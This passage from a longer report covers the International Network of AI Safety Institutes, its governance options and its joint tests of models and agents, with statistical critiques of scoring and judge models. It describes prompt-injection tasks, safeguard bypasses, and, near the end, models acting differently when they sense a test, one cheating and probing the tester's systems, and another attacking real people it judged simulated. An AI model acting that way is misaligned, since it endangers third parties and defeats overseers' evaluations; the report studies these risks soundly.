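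Fort would trust a small like-minded group with safety thresholds, in this case the Seoul signatories working through the Network. The signatories could also write shared testing practices and later submit them to SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. Most institutes would first need a broader mandate and more staff.

Fort's next option is a partnership between the US and China, with or without the other Seoul signatories. It scores high on expertise and medium on the other criteria, and would suit work on trust-building procedures, such as incident response plans. China had no official institute at the time, although Fort names organisations that did comparable work. The larger obstacle was American suspicion of China's conduct in standards bodies.

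SC 42 itself is the globally inclusive option, and it then had 39 participating and 26 observing members. National standards bodies usually hold its seats, so an institute could advise its country's body or try to get one of its own experts into a working group.

Fort wanted institutes to take part in all three at once and keep them consistent. That would be hard for an organisation with a dozen employees, and there is a good argument for starting with whichever group can produce a usable method soonest.

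CSIS made nine recommendations, mostly about focus. It said the Network should begin with a few achievable projects, publish a clear statement of its goals and a research agenda, and meet perhaps every six months. Over the medium term, the Network should agree on an approach to testing. Members that contributed more should have more say, and the US should aim to lead. New members would have to show they had something to contribute.

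The common approach to testing was meant to let governments measure models the same way while setting different requirements. One country could demand a more robust model than another, but both would mean the same thing by "robust". CSIS also hoped that institutes might eventually play a role like that of the US road safety agency, whose five-star crash ratings manufacturers use in their advertising.

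*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed a more formal structure. Core members with established institutes would vote, associate members with newer programmes would join working groups, and companies, universities and other outsiders could be observers. China, or particular Chinese research organisations, could join below the core tier. Some joint funding would pay for a small secretariat with permanent British and American staff and one to three rotating members.

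They insisted that access to unreleased models stay within bilateral agreements, because the models' details are commercially valuable and could help others copy a dangerous system. Companies also had a reason to cooperate with the British and American governments, which had power over them at home, while the Network had no such power.

*Safer together*, an article by the non-profit The Future Society, also suggested that members could recognise each other's evaluations, so that a model tested in one country would not need the same test in nine others. It compared a secretariat that rotates between countries, one that stays in a single country and one inside an organisation such as the UN or the OECD. Rotation spreads influence but loses institutional memory, a fixed host provides continuity but may dominate, and an international organisation adds both legitimacy and bureaucracy. The article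 also warned against too much specialisation, because a political change could end cooperation and leave members without skills they had relied on a partner to provide.

### What the members adopted in San Francisco

The Network met for the first time in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The fact sheet that NIST published for the launch lists four priority areas:

- research on AI safety
- best practices for testing and evaluating models
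- common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results
- global inclusion and information sharing.

The members, with the US as the first chair, also agreed on a mission statement and set out a research agenda on "synthetic content", meaning text, images, audio or video that AI produces. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for that research. The sum includes one year of a four-year South Korean commitment and $3.8 million of American aid that also covered broader work on safe AI abroad.

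The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) describes a good risk assessment as actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. "Actionable" means the result should directly inform decisions, for example by comparing the risk with a threshold set in advance. "Reproducible" means an independent evaluator could repeat and check the assessment. The EU's AI Office coordinated the text with the UK, according to the European Commission. Each member remained free to assess risks in its own way.

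The Network therefore had much of what CSIS had recommended: a mission statement, a research agenda (on one subject), a short list of priorities and an American chair. It is hard to credit CSIS, though, because the US had announced in September that the meeting would settle priorities and, as host, was an obvious first chair. The Network kept meeting, and by July 2025, when it met in Vancouver, it was on its third joint test, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

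At the launch, the members announced no voting tiers, secretariat, common budget or mutual recognition of evaluations, and left governance and the schedule of meetings to be discussed in San Francisco. The $11 million was a set of separate pledges, not a fund the Network controlled. Scientists from governments outside the Network attended, a small step towards the observers that Adan and colleagues had in mind.

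The Network most resembled the Seoul group among Fort's options, but it was a forum for sharing practices and did not set standards. China did not join. Each member could still work through SC 42 via its national standards body.

Donald Trump had won the US presidential election two weeks earlier, and TIME reported that nobody knew what this would mean for the new chair, the American institute. In October, large AI companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had asked Congress to make the institute more secure by authorising it before the end of the year. At the San Francisco meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and supported mandatory testing, but said governments had to be careful about how they did it.

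### Three institutes test one model

The joint test that members discussed in San Francisco gave good reason for such care. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes, with advice from other members, tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results.

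They used three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains primary-school arithmetic word problems. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about short passages, including some that can't be answered from the passage, to test whether the model invents a reply. MMMLU tests knowledge in fourteen languages.

The Network acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably saturated, meaning that leading models already did so well on them that the scores were of little use for comparing models. It used them anyway because it wanted to study the process of testing together. An easy, familiar benchmark suits this purpose fairly well. People rarely dispute the correct answer to a school arithmetic problem, so disagreements between laboratories are easier to trace.

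Engineers from the three institutes met weekly and wrote down their choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's output and how long an answer could be. They also tried two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect, to learn how well the tools worked together.

The results on the two benchmarks that all three institutes ran were:

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompting on SQuAD 2.0 |
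|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, then 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

### Why chance cannot explain the arithmetic scores

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved problems before each question and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight problems, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the US score.

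GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of problems, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the two institutes this gives:

US: √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319) ≈ 0.0051, or 0.51 points

Singapore, first score: √(0.899 × 0.101 / 1,319) ≈ 0.0083, or 0.83 points.

The same formula gives 0.61 points for the UK. The British and American figures match the margins the Network published, so those margins are almost certainly single standard errors on the full test set.

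If the two scores came from independent samples of problems, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(0.51² + 0.83²) ≈ 0.97 points.

The 6.5-point gap is about 6.7 times as large. Chance would produce a gap that big less than once in ten billion comparisons.

Even this calculation overstates how much of the difference chance could explain, because both institutes used the same problems. Chance could affect the results only through randomness in the model's answers, and an institute can remove most of that by setting the model to choose its most probable output. Yet the two institutes' results differed by the equivalent of 86 problems.

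The calculation shows that something in the method differed. To find out what, the institutes shared their code and logs and read through the model's answers together. They traced the differences to output parsing and token limits. Parsing is the step in which software picks the final answer out of the model's text. Software that expects only "18" can mark a correct answer of "18 dollars" wrong. A token is a word or part of a word, and a limit on tokens can cut the model off before it reaches its answer. After the institutes aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, within about three problems of the American result.

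So the score of 89.9 partly measured Singapore's software. Nobody could have known this from the score alone, because 89.9 is plausible for a good model and a standard error of 0.83 would have made it look precise.

The UK's score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, a gap of about two standard errors if the samples are again assumed to be independent. The UK doesn't seem to have used the eight examples that the other two shared, which may explain the gap, but the Network's account leaves this unclear.

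### Prompting on SQuAD 2.0, and the languages test

The differences on SQuAD 2.0 were larger. They arose because the institutes had deliberately written their prompts differently to see how much it would affect the results, not because any of them had made a mistake.

The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct answer that the model gave:

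F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the expected answer is "Marie Curie" and the model outputs "physicist Marie Curie". Two of the three words in the output match, so precision is 2/3. Both expected words appear, so recall is 1. The F1 score is therefore 0.8, although most people would call the answer right. A prompt that asks for as few words as possible can raise the score without making the model better at reading.

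The US institute spent extra time optimising its prompt and got 82.7, while the UK institute gave basic instructions and got 73.3. The 9.4-point gap is nearly 19 standard errors. The US added both step-by-step reasoning and detailed instructions, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Singapore's score of 77.5 suggests that a few examples also helped.

Debugging would not make these scores agree, and it isn't obvious that they should. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do when someone refines the prompt, while the British score may be closer to what an ordinary user would see. The Network preferred to report a range of scores across several prompting strategies, and it noted that the right amount of optimisation depends on the purpose of the test.

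Only the US ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the US institute had given it worked examples in English even for questions in other languages, so the test may have exaggerated the gap. Members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests, which they did in 2025.

### What a score threshold would need

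In its risk assessment statement, the Network suggested comparing results with thresholds, and a law could do the same. If a regulator had required 95% on GSM8K before a company could sell a model to schools, the same Llama 3.1 model would have passed in the US and failed in the UK and Singapore on the first set of scores. After the corrections, it would have passed in Singapore too but still failed in the UK by about three problems. With a threshold of 80 on SQuAD 2.0, it would have passed only in the US.

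A longer test would not solve this. With ten times as many problems, the standard error of the American GSM8K score would fall from 0.51 to about 0.16, but a faulty parser would still reject the same share of correct answers.

The regulator could instead require models to exceed the threshold by a set margin. That margin would have to be at least 9.4 points to cover the score differences caused by prompting on SQuAD 2.0, which leaves no room for it on a benchmark where good models score in the 90s.

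The problem is more serious for dangerous capabilities, where a high score brings stricter rules, because developers have an incentive to prefer the tester with the weakest prompt. If a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks behaved like SQuAD 2.0, a model could stay under a threshold of 80 because the laboratory had not tried very hard. Rules based on such tests should therefore specify how much effort testers must make, and probably use the best score from an agreed set of strategies. A typical score would make more sense for measuring reliability in ordinary use.

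The pilot also makes mutual recognition look premature, at least for numerical scores. If the US had been bound to accept Singapore's first result, it would have accepted a faulty score of 89.9. Singapore found the fault because two other institutes had repeated its test, the kind of duplication that mutual recognition is meant to remove. A shared reference model could expose such faults before anyone relied on the results. The Network made the more modest suggestion that institutes register their methods before testing and agree in advance on how to report negative results.

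These difficulties would probably be worse on the tests that matter most, such as evaluations of AI agents. Each GSM8K answer is a single number, and three expert teams still disagreed about how to read it. Evaluating an agent involves many more choices, including which tools it gets, how many steps it may take and what counts as finishing the task. The Network listed agent design among the small differences that can change a result.

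The institutes were able to fix the GSM8K scores only because they were free to show each other everything. Anyone could download Llama 3.1, and the questions were public. Contracts may prevent an institute from sharing logs of its tests on an unreleased model, and Adan and colleagues had good reasons for keeping access to unreleased models out of the Network.

Pairs of institutes can still test a model together. In the same week as the San Francisco meeting, the UK and US institutes shared preliminary findings from their pre-release test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to TIME, both found that users could routinely bypass its safeguards. This agreement is easier to trust than agreement on a score would be, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, however the tester found it. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a model is secure,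 since a better prompt might have worked.

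## 2025: joint tests in ten languages and of AI agents

In 2025 the Network ran two more joint tests, both much harder to score than school arithmetic. Testers had to decide whether a model had answered dubious requests acceptably in ten languages, and, in the second test, whether an AI agent had behaved safely over a series of actions. The models are now out of date, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but anyone who designs such a test today will face the same problems of method.

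### One set of prompts in ten languages

The Network completed the language test in February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and every other founding member except the United States took part. The full account is by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The test had five steps:

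1. The participants chose 699 prompts from three public datasets. Of these, 251 tried to make a model ignore its instructions ("jailbreaking") and 148 concerned private information. Intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 prompts each. The set included some harmless prompts that resembled everyday questions.
2. The institutes translated the prompts into nine languages besides English, often by correcting a machine translation. They count over 6,000 new translations, although some languages got only part of the set.
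3. Singapore's institute put the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and recorded the answers.
4. A third model acted as judge. It labelled each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and noted whether it was a refusal.
5. People who knew the language labelled the same answers. Where they disagreed with the judge, the human label counted.

An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not encourage or enable harm. For jailbreaks, the label depended on a specific question, such as whether the model had revealed a password.

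Averaged over the languages, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The results don't show which model was which. Both models stayed within about 10 to 15 points of their English scores in every language. They were weakest against jailbreaks and, in most languages, strongest on intellectual property. In Japan's analysis, jailbreaks worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%.

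English was not always the safest language. On privacy, the two models scored about 8 and 14 points lower in English than in the best other language. The average gap between French and English was only about 1 point, but only because larger differences cancelled out. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks. A single score per language can therefore miss much of what a user or regulator would want to know.

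It is also unclear how well some of these scores measure safety in the language tested, because models often answered in another language. One model answered the Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. For Telugu, more than 75% of one model's answers were in English. This realistically tests what happens when somebody types a question in Telugu, but it gives little evidence of how safely the model writes Telugu.

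Models could also be rated safe because they were incompetent. The one Telugu annotator often labelled answers harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. In French, a model got credit for resisting a disguised request that it had failed to decode. These are problems of construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and more prompts would not fix them.

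### How much the judge model missed

Human annotators take a long time to read thousands of answers in ten languages, so the participants wanted to know whether a judge model could replace them. The judge model and the annotators disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages they disagreed in 5% of cases or fewer.

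These rates are hard to interpret, partly because they seem to mix whether an answer was acceptable with whether it counted as a refusal. France's institute found that the judge and its annotators agreed on acceptability 97% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about what counted as a refusal.

A low rate can also hide a poor judge. Japan published full counts for 400 of its prompts. For one model, the Japanese annotators rejected 81 of the 400 answers, and the judge accepted 40 of those 81. The judge never rejected an answer that the annotators had accepted. When all the errors run in one direction like this,

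disagreement rate = share of bad answers × share of bad answers that the judge misses.

For this model that is 0.2025 × 0.494, or 10%. For the other model, the annotators rejected only 30 answers and the judge accepted 19 of them, which gives 0.075 × 0.633, or just under 5%. The second figure is lower because there were fewer bad answers to miss, even though the judge missed a larger share of them. A judge that accepted all of the other model's answers would have disagreed with the annotators in only 7.5% of cases.

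The judge's labels would also have narrowed the gap between the two models' scores. The annotators accepted 79.8% of the first model's answers and 92.5% of the second's, a gap of 12.8 points. With the judge's labels, the scores would have been 89.8% and 97.3%, a gap of 7.5 points.

The judge seems less promising as a screening tool than Japan's team thought. The team's reason was that it raised no false alarms, but its only mistakes about acceptability were to let harmful answers through, which is the more serious mistake in safety screening. Reviewers could safely have skipped the answers it rejected, but these were only 41 out of 400 for the first model and 11 for the second.

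Disagreement most often arose when an answer began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The judge often treated the warning as sufficient. In Farsi, it detected refusals only when they came at the start, but Farsi answers tended to explain first and decline later. It also rejected a Farsi story about a character with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted an English version in which the character had a Western name. One example is not enough to tell whether the name or the language caused the difference, but neither should affect the judgment.

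The human labels were also imperfect. Four Korean reviewers disagreed substantially in several cases, and a single reviewer could change their mind on a second reading. The Cantonese annotator accepted an answer explaining how to fake a video of a public figure because it carried a warning and the guidelines seemed to allow that, while annotators elsewhere rejected answers of the same type. In Japan the annotators could see the judge's verdict as they worked, which may have influenced them, so the true disagreement could be larger than 18.9%. But Vij and colleagues found that when a prompt got different labels in English and another language, the answers differed in over 80% of cases, so most of the variation between languages came from the models rather than the annotators.

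### A poem that is out of copyright in Canada

Canada's institute prepared the Cantonese prompts in the Hong Kong dialect, with traditional characters and Hong Kong references, but judged the answers from the position of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, under Canadian law. This created a problem that better annotators could not have solved. One prompt, which tested whether a model would help to infringe copyright, concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and the copyright in his work expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, so the prompt no longer asked for anything illegal.

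If a model prints the whole poem, an annotator in Toronto should accept the answer, but one in Paris should reject it, because EU copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death and protects Eliot's work until the end of 2035. Both would be right, and their scores would differ by one point on the 100 intellectual property prompts. Hong Kong, like Canada at the time, used 50 years, so the move from Hong Kong to Canada makes no difference for this poem.

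One remedy is to state in advance whose law applies to each prompt. This keeps the test realistic for each country, but the countries' scores then no longer measure quite the same thing. Another remedy is to remove every prompt whose correct answer depends on local law, which makes the countries' scores comparable but narrows the test. Privacy prompts raise the same problem, because countries differ on which personal details are public.

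This complicates any plan for one country to accept another's test reports. A laboratory report on a television's power consumption means the same thing in Seoul and Washington, but testers who report that 90% of a model's answers were "acceptable" would have to name the jurisdiction, and a foreign regulator might have to rescore part of the test. Tests of capability, such as whether a model can solve a given problem, mostly avoid this difficulty.

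### Testing agents for fraud and leaks

The Network published its next exercise, on agents, on 17 July 2025. It was meant to improve testing methods, not to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on cybersecurity.

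In Singapore's part, each of two models received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, which now included Hindi but no longer Cantonese or Malay. The agent could call on a selection of 132 tools, for example to send an email or read a file. All the tools were simulated, so the agent moved no real money and sent no real messages. Two judge models and human annotators then read the agent's whole trajectory, meaning the task, its reasoning, every tool call and the final output.

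The tasks came in three types. In 93, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused. In 38, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent read during the task contained a planted instruction, for example to send private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored or refused the planted instruction, and failed if it refused the user's request. In the other 25, the request was innocent but vague or risky, such as emailing a person who shared a name with somebody else. The agent passed if it did the job safely or asked for clarification.

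The mean pass rate across the nine languages was about 46% for Model A, a large closed model, and about 23% for Model B, a smaller open-weight one. Model A did better in every language.

These percentages are easy to misread because refusing is right for one type of task and wrong for the other two. Consider an agent that refuses everything. It passes all 93 malicious tasks and fails the other 63, so it scores

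93 / 156 ≈ 60%.

That is higher than Model A's 57%, the best overall rate in the exercise's main results, yet the agent would be useless. Two institutes made recommendations that seem right. France's concluded that a global pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret and that testers should report each type of task separately, and South Korea's wanted a separate refusal rate.

The same mixing weakens the comparison with the language test. Agents had lower pass rates than chatbots had in that test, and Seah and colleagues suggest, with caveats, that safety is harder for agents. That may well be true, but the scoring rules had also changed. An incoherent answer could count as harmless in the language test, whereas an agent that bungled a harmless task failed. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

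Agents also sometimes got better safety scores because they were less capable. Model B resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute thought this was probably because the model was worse at following any instructions in Farsi, and it expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved. This is a good reason not to assume that a model's safety score in a weakly supported language will last.

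Canada also tried a separate filter, a small model that flags harmful prompts before they reach the agent. It flagged 96.5% of the leak prompts in both Farsi and Telugu, and 99% or more of the fraud prompts. The first figure matches 28 of the 29 malicious leak tasks, so Canada probably tested only the malicious ones. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the filter would let harmless requests through, which it also has to do.

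### Whether 156 tasks can rank nine languages

Model A's pass rates ran from about 33% to 57% across the languages. It is tempting to put them in order, but each rate rests on only 156 tasks. For a pass rate of 46%, the standard error is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.040, or 4.0 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far in each direction, about ±8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 54%. When two languages each have an error this large, the 95% interval for the difference between their rates is about √2 × 7.8, or ±11 points.

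If Model A had the same true pass rate of 46% in all nine languages, independent sets of 156 tasks would still leave its highest and lowest scores about 12 points apart on average, by chance alone. The actual spread was about twice that, so some differences are probably real. The gap of about 25 points between Model A's English and Telugu scores is a safe example. The order of the languages in between means very little. To narrow each interval to ±3 points, the testers would have needed about 1,060 tasks per language.

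As in the 2024 pilot, this calculation overstates the role of chance, because all nine languages had translations of the same tasks. Testers can therefore compare results task by task. South Korea's institute did this for 239 results, and the English and Korean results matched in 180 of them. Of the other 59, the agent passed only in English 50 times and only in Korean 9 times. If language made no difference, those 59 would split like coin tosses, with an average of 29.5 on each side and a standard deviation of √59 / 2, or about 3.8. A count of 50 is more than five standard deviations above that average.

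So chance is a poor explanation for the Korean gap, but translation could account for it without a real difference in safety. The institutes had to translate parts of the tools' code along with the tasks, and a tool could fail if a name was translated in one place but not the other. In Hindi and Telugu, agents sometimes turned a person's name back into English letters, and the tool then couldn't find the person. The tasks also differed slightly between countries. Singapore's Hindi version replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with an Indian one, which makes the task more realistic in Hindi but less like the other versions.

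The annotators were a third source of variation. Model B's pass rate on the 25 harmless but risky tasks in English is 28% (seven tasks) in Japan's account and 12% (three tasks) in Australia's. Some annotators were also more willing than others to mark a result "not applicable" when a technical failure made it hard to judge.

The main results of both language exercises came from a single run of each model in each language. In the first, the testers had checked some languages with repeated runs and found the results consistent enough. In the second, South Korea ran Model A five times at each of eleven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and saw no significant change in its average pass rate. Randomness in the models was therefore probably a smaller problem than translation or the small number of tasks, though judge models scored the Korean check.

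### When a judge's errors cancel out

Agents proved harder to judge than chatbots. The stronger judge disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the weaker one in 23% to 41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the British institute now called the AI Security Institute. Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili had the highest rates of disagreement.

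Some disagreements were about whether the task was harmful; both judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as benign. Other disagreements were about how far the agent had gone. If it began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, human annotators usually counted this partial compliance as a failure, while a judge might pass it because the agent had not finished. In at least one case, a judge noted that the agent had started the task but still labelled the result an outright refusal.

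In most languages the judges were more lenient than people, so it might seem possible to subtract a few points and carry on. Japan's detailed results show why that would be unsafe. Its institute compared one judge with human annotators on Model A's English tasks, and its percentages convert to these counts:

| Type of task | Tasks | Human passes | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
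| Harmless request with a planted instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless but risky request | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

Compared with the annotators, the judge passed 15 too many tasks involving harmful requests and 15 too few involving planted instructions, so both overall pass rates were 56%. Comparing only those rates would miss that the judge's and annotators' verdicts differed on at least 30 of the 156 tasks.

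A tester relying on a judge should therefore compare its verdicts with people's on each type of task, and count its misses separately from its false alarms. The judge's prompt also matters. France's institute noticed that the exercise's prompt asked judges to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. It wrote a version without that question, which removed at least one way for a judge to go wrong.

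UK AISI concluded that AI judges could give a rough indication but could not yet reliably replace people in evaluating agent trajectories. The judges were 2025 models. Newer ones may well be better, but testers can find out only by having people label a sample again.

### The cybersecurity part

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests to find out which of a tester's choices change an agent's score. Institutes from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the tests.

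The testers used two open models, labelled E and F, and two public benchmarks. Cybench has 40 professional-level exercises, and the testers ran it with software that CAISI had built. Intercode has 79 exercises, which are generally easier. In each exercise, the agent works inside an isolated computer and has to find a hidden piece of text that proves it has solved the problem. Scoring is much simpler than in the fraud tests because the agent either submits the right text or doesn't.

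The testers gave each agent ten attempts per exercise, a temperature of 0.7, command-line and programming tools, and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time, trying four other temperatures, doubling the token budget, rewording the agent's instructions and removing one kind of tool.

To separate the effects, they used HiBayES, a statistical framework from the British institute. A simple average would treat ten attempts at one exercise as if they were ten different exercises, and would make the results look more certain than they are. The hierarchical model instead treats attempts as belonging to exercises and exercises as belonging to benchmarks. In outline, if *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, a model of this kind has the form

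ln(p / (1 − p)) = benchmark + exercise + AI model + temperature + tokens + tools + instructions + (temperature × AI model).

The last term allows temperature to affect the two AI models differently. A Bayesian analysis starts from a stated assumption, here that each setting probably has little or no effect, and updates it with the data. It produces an estimate for each term with a 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true effect with 95% probability if the assumptions hold.

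The choice of benchmark mattered most by a wide margin. In the baseline runs for the test of reworded instructions, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode attempts and 10.5% of Cybench attempts, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing a tool had a significant effect. Higher temperatures worsened the performance of one of the two models.

Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which model that was. They name Model E in their analysis but Model F in their list of key findings, and UK AISI repeats the latter in its summary. The analysis is probably right, because it includes an explanation. The testers had restricted Model F to its more likely next words, which limits the effect of a higher temperature, but had left Model E unrestricted. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried about 140% more distinct actions on Intercode and its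 average score fell by 39%. A shared method therefore needs to specify more than the temperature, because two laboratories could both use 0.7 and still run different tests if their other sampling settings differ.

For both Model E and Model F, the returns from larger token budgets flattened out before 1 million tokens. Model E used up its whole budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the budget to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. It had often been repeating plans that had already failed. Model F tended to stop long before the limit.

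This finding is the most likely to be out of date. UK AISI warns that a stronger model may turn a larger token budget into real progress, in which case a limit set too low would understate what the model can do. Testers can still use the procedure, plotting successes against tokens for a comparable model and setting the limit well past the point where the curve flattens.

Running more attempts also had limited value. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts per exercise and then levelled off. With *T* exercises and *k* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is roughly

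B / T + W / (T × k),

where *B* is the variation between exercises and *W* the variation between attempts at the same exercise. More attempts shrink only the second term. After a while the only way to learn more is to add exercises.

Repeated attempts are still useful for estimating how likely an agent is to succeed at least once. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode exercises on some attempts and failed them on others. If an agent has a 20% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Someone who wants to break into a system may need to succeed only once, so for dangerous capabilities the chance of at least one success is arguably the better number to report. If a government set a threshold without saying which number it meant, this agent's result could be read as either 20% or 89%.

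Removing a tool made little difference to success rates because the agents found ways around it, for example by starting one tool from inside another. But when the testers took away the programming tool on Intercode, these workarounds raised token use about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F.

Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one Intercode exercise gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. Another exercise needed a download that the isolated computer apparently couldn't make, and both agents failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. An automated scan flagged problems with internet access in nearly all of the roughly 40 exercises that the agents usually failed, and in very few of the easy ones. Such scans make mistakes, and a more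 capable agent might have found a way to work without internet access. Even so, some of the hard exercises may have been hard mainly because the agents had no internet connection.

UK AISI has described another cyber evaluation that it accidentally misconfigured, which made the task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Checking that every task has a solution therefore makes testing safer, as well as preventing impossible tasks from lowering scores.

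### Agents that recognise a test

The simulated tools in the fraud test kept the public safe, but they were not always convincing. One imitation of a code-search service, for example, didn't accept the search terms that the real one does. Some agents remarked that they were in a simulation. One agent, instructed to invent a person and apply for a US social security number in that name, did so and added that such simulations should be used responsibly. Annotators noticed at least two such cases for Model A in English and at least five for Model B, out of 156 tasks each.

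Annotators could count these remarks because the agents wrote them down. Later models may be harder to monitor. Typically, a second model monitors an agent by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports pre-release tests indicating that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

It matters for testing whether a model acts differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic reported signs that this happens. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal workings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or even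 its direction.

There is evidence for both directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a programming task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, so the exact numbers may not hold up, but a fall as large as Fable 5.2's suggests that an ordinary test could make such a model look better than it is.

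The agent with the invented applicant seems to have reasoned the other way, that a harmful action was acceptable because nothing was real. An incident at the British institute in July 2026 is a strong reason not to discount such a failure on the grounds that the model might have refused in real life. During a cyber evaluation, another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. They found that the model frequently decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that real people would be harmed. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

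A model's awareness that it is being tested can raise or lower its scores, so testers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. In 2025 the Network advised making tasks and tools more realistic, which is sensible but may not be enough as models get better at recognising tests. Running the same tasks with and without a cue that they are a test, as peralice did, would at least measure the effect. A joint exercise could do this, but it would have to run everything twice.

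## 2025: national priorities diverge and the Network drops "safety" from its name

In 2025 the governments behind these joint tests disagreed more than their engineers did. Between February and December, the British institute, the American institute and the Network all dropped "safety" from their names. The United States, the Network's first chair, is not on the published participant lists for either of the year's main joint tests.

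### The Paris declaration

France hosted an AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It had more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, while the UK had limited its earlier summit to about 100 people from 30 countries. The French agenda went beyond safety to investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the final declaration, but the United States and the UK did not.

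Britain and the United States had different reasons. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. DW (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance also warned against "excessive regulation" at the summit.

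Signing would have changed little about testing. The declaration called for safe and secure AI, but its concrete projects were a public-interest AI platform, work on environmental effects and a network of observatories to study jobs. The US institute had no part in the summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), and its absence was a better sign of what was coming.

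### Two institutes change their names

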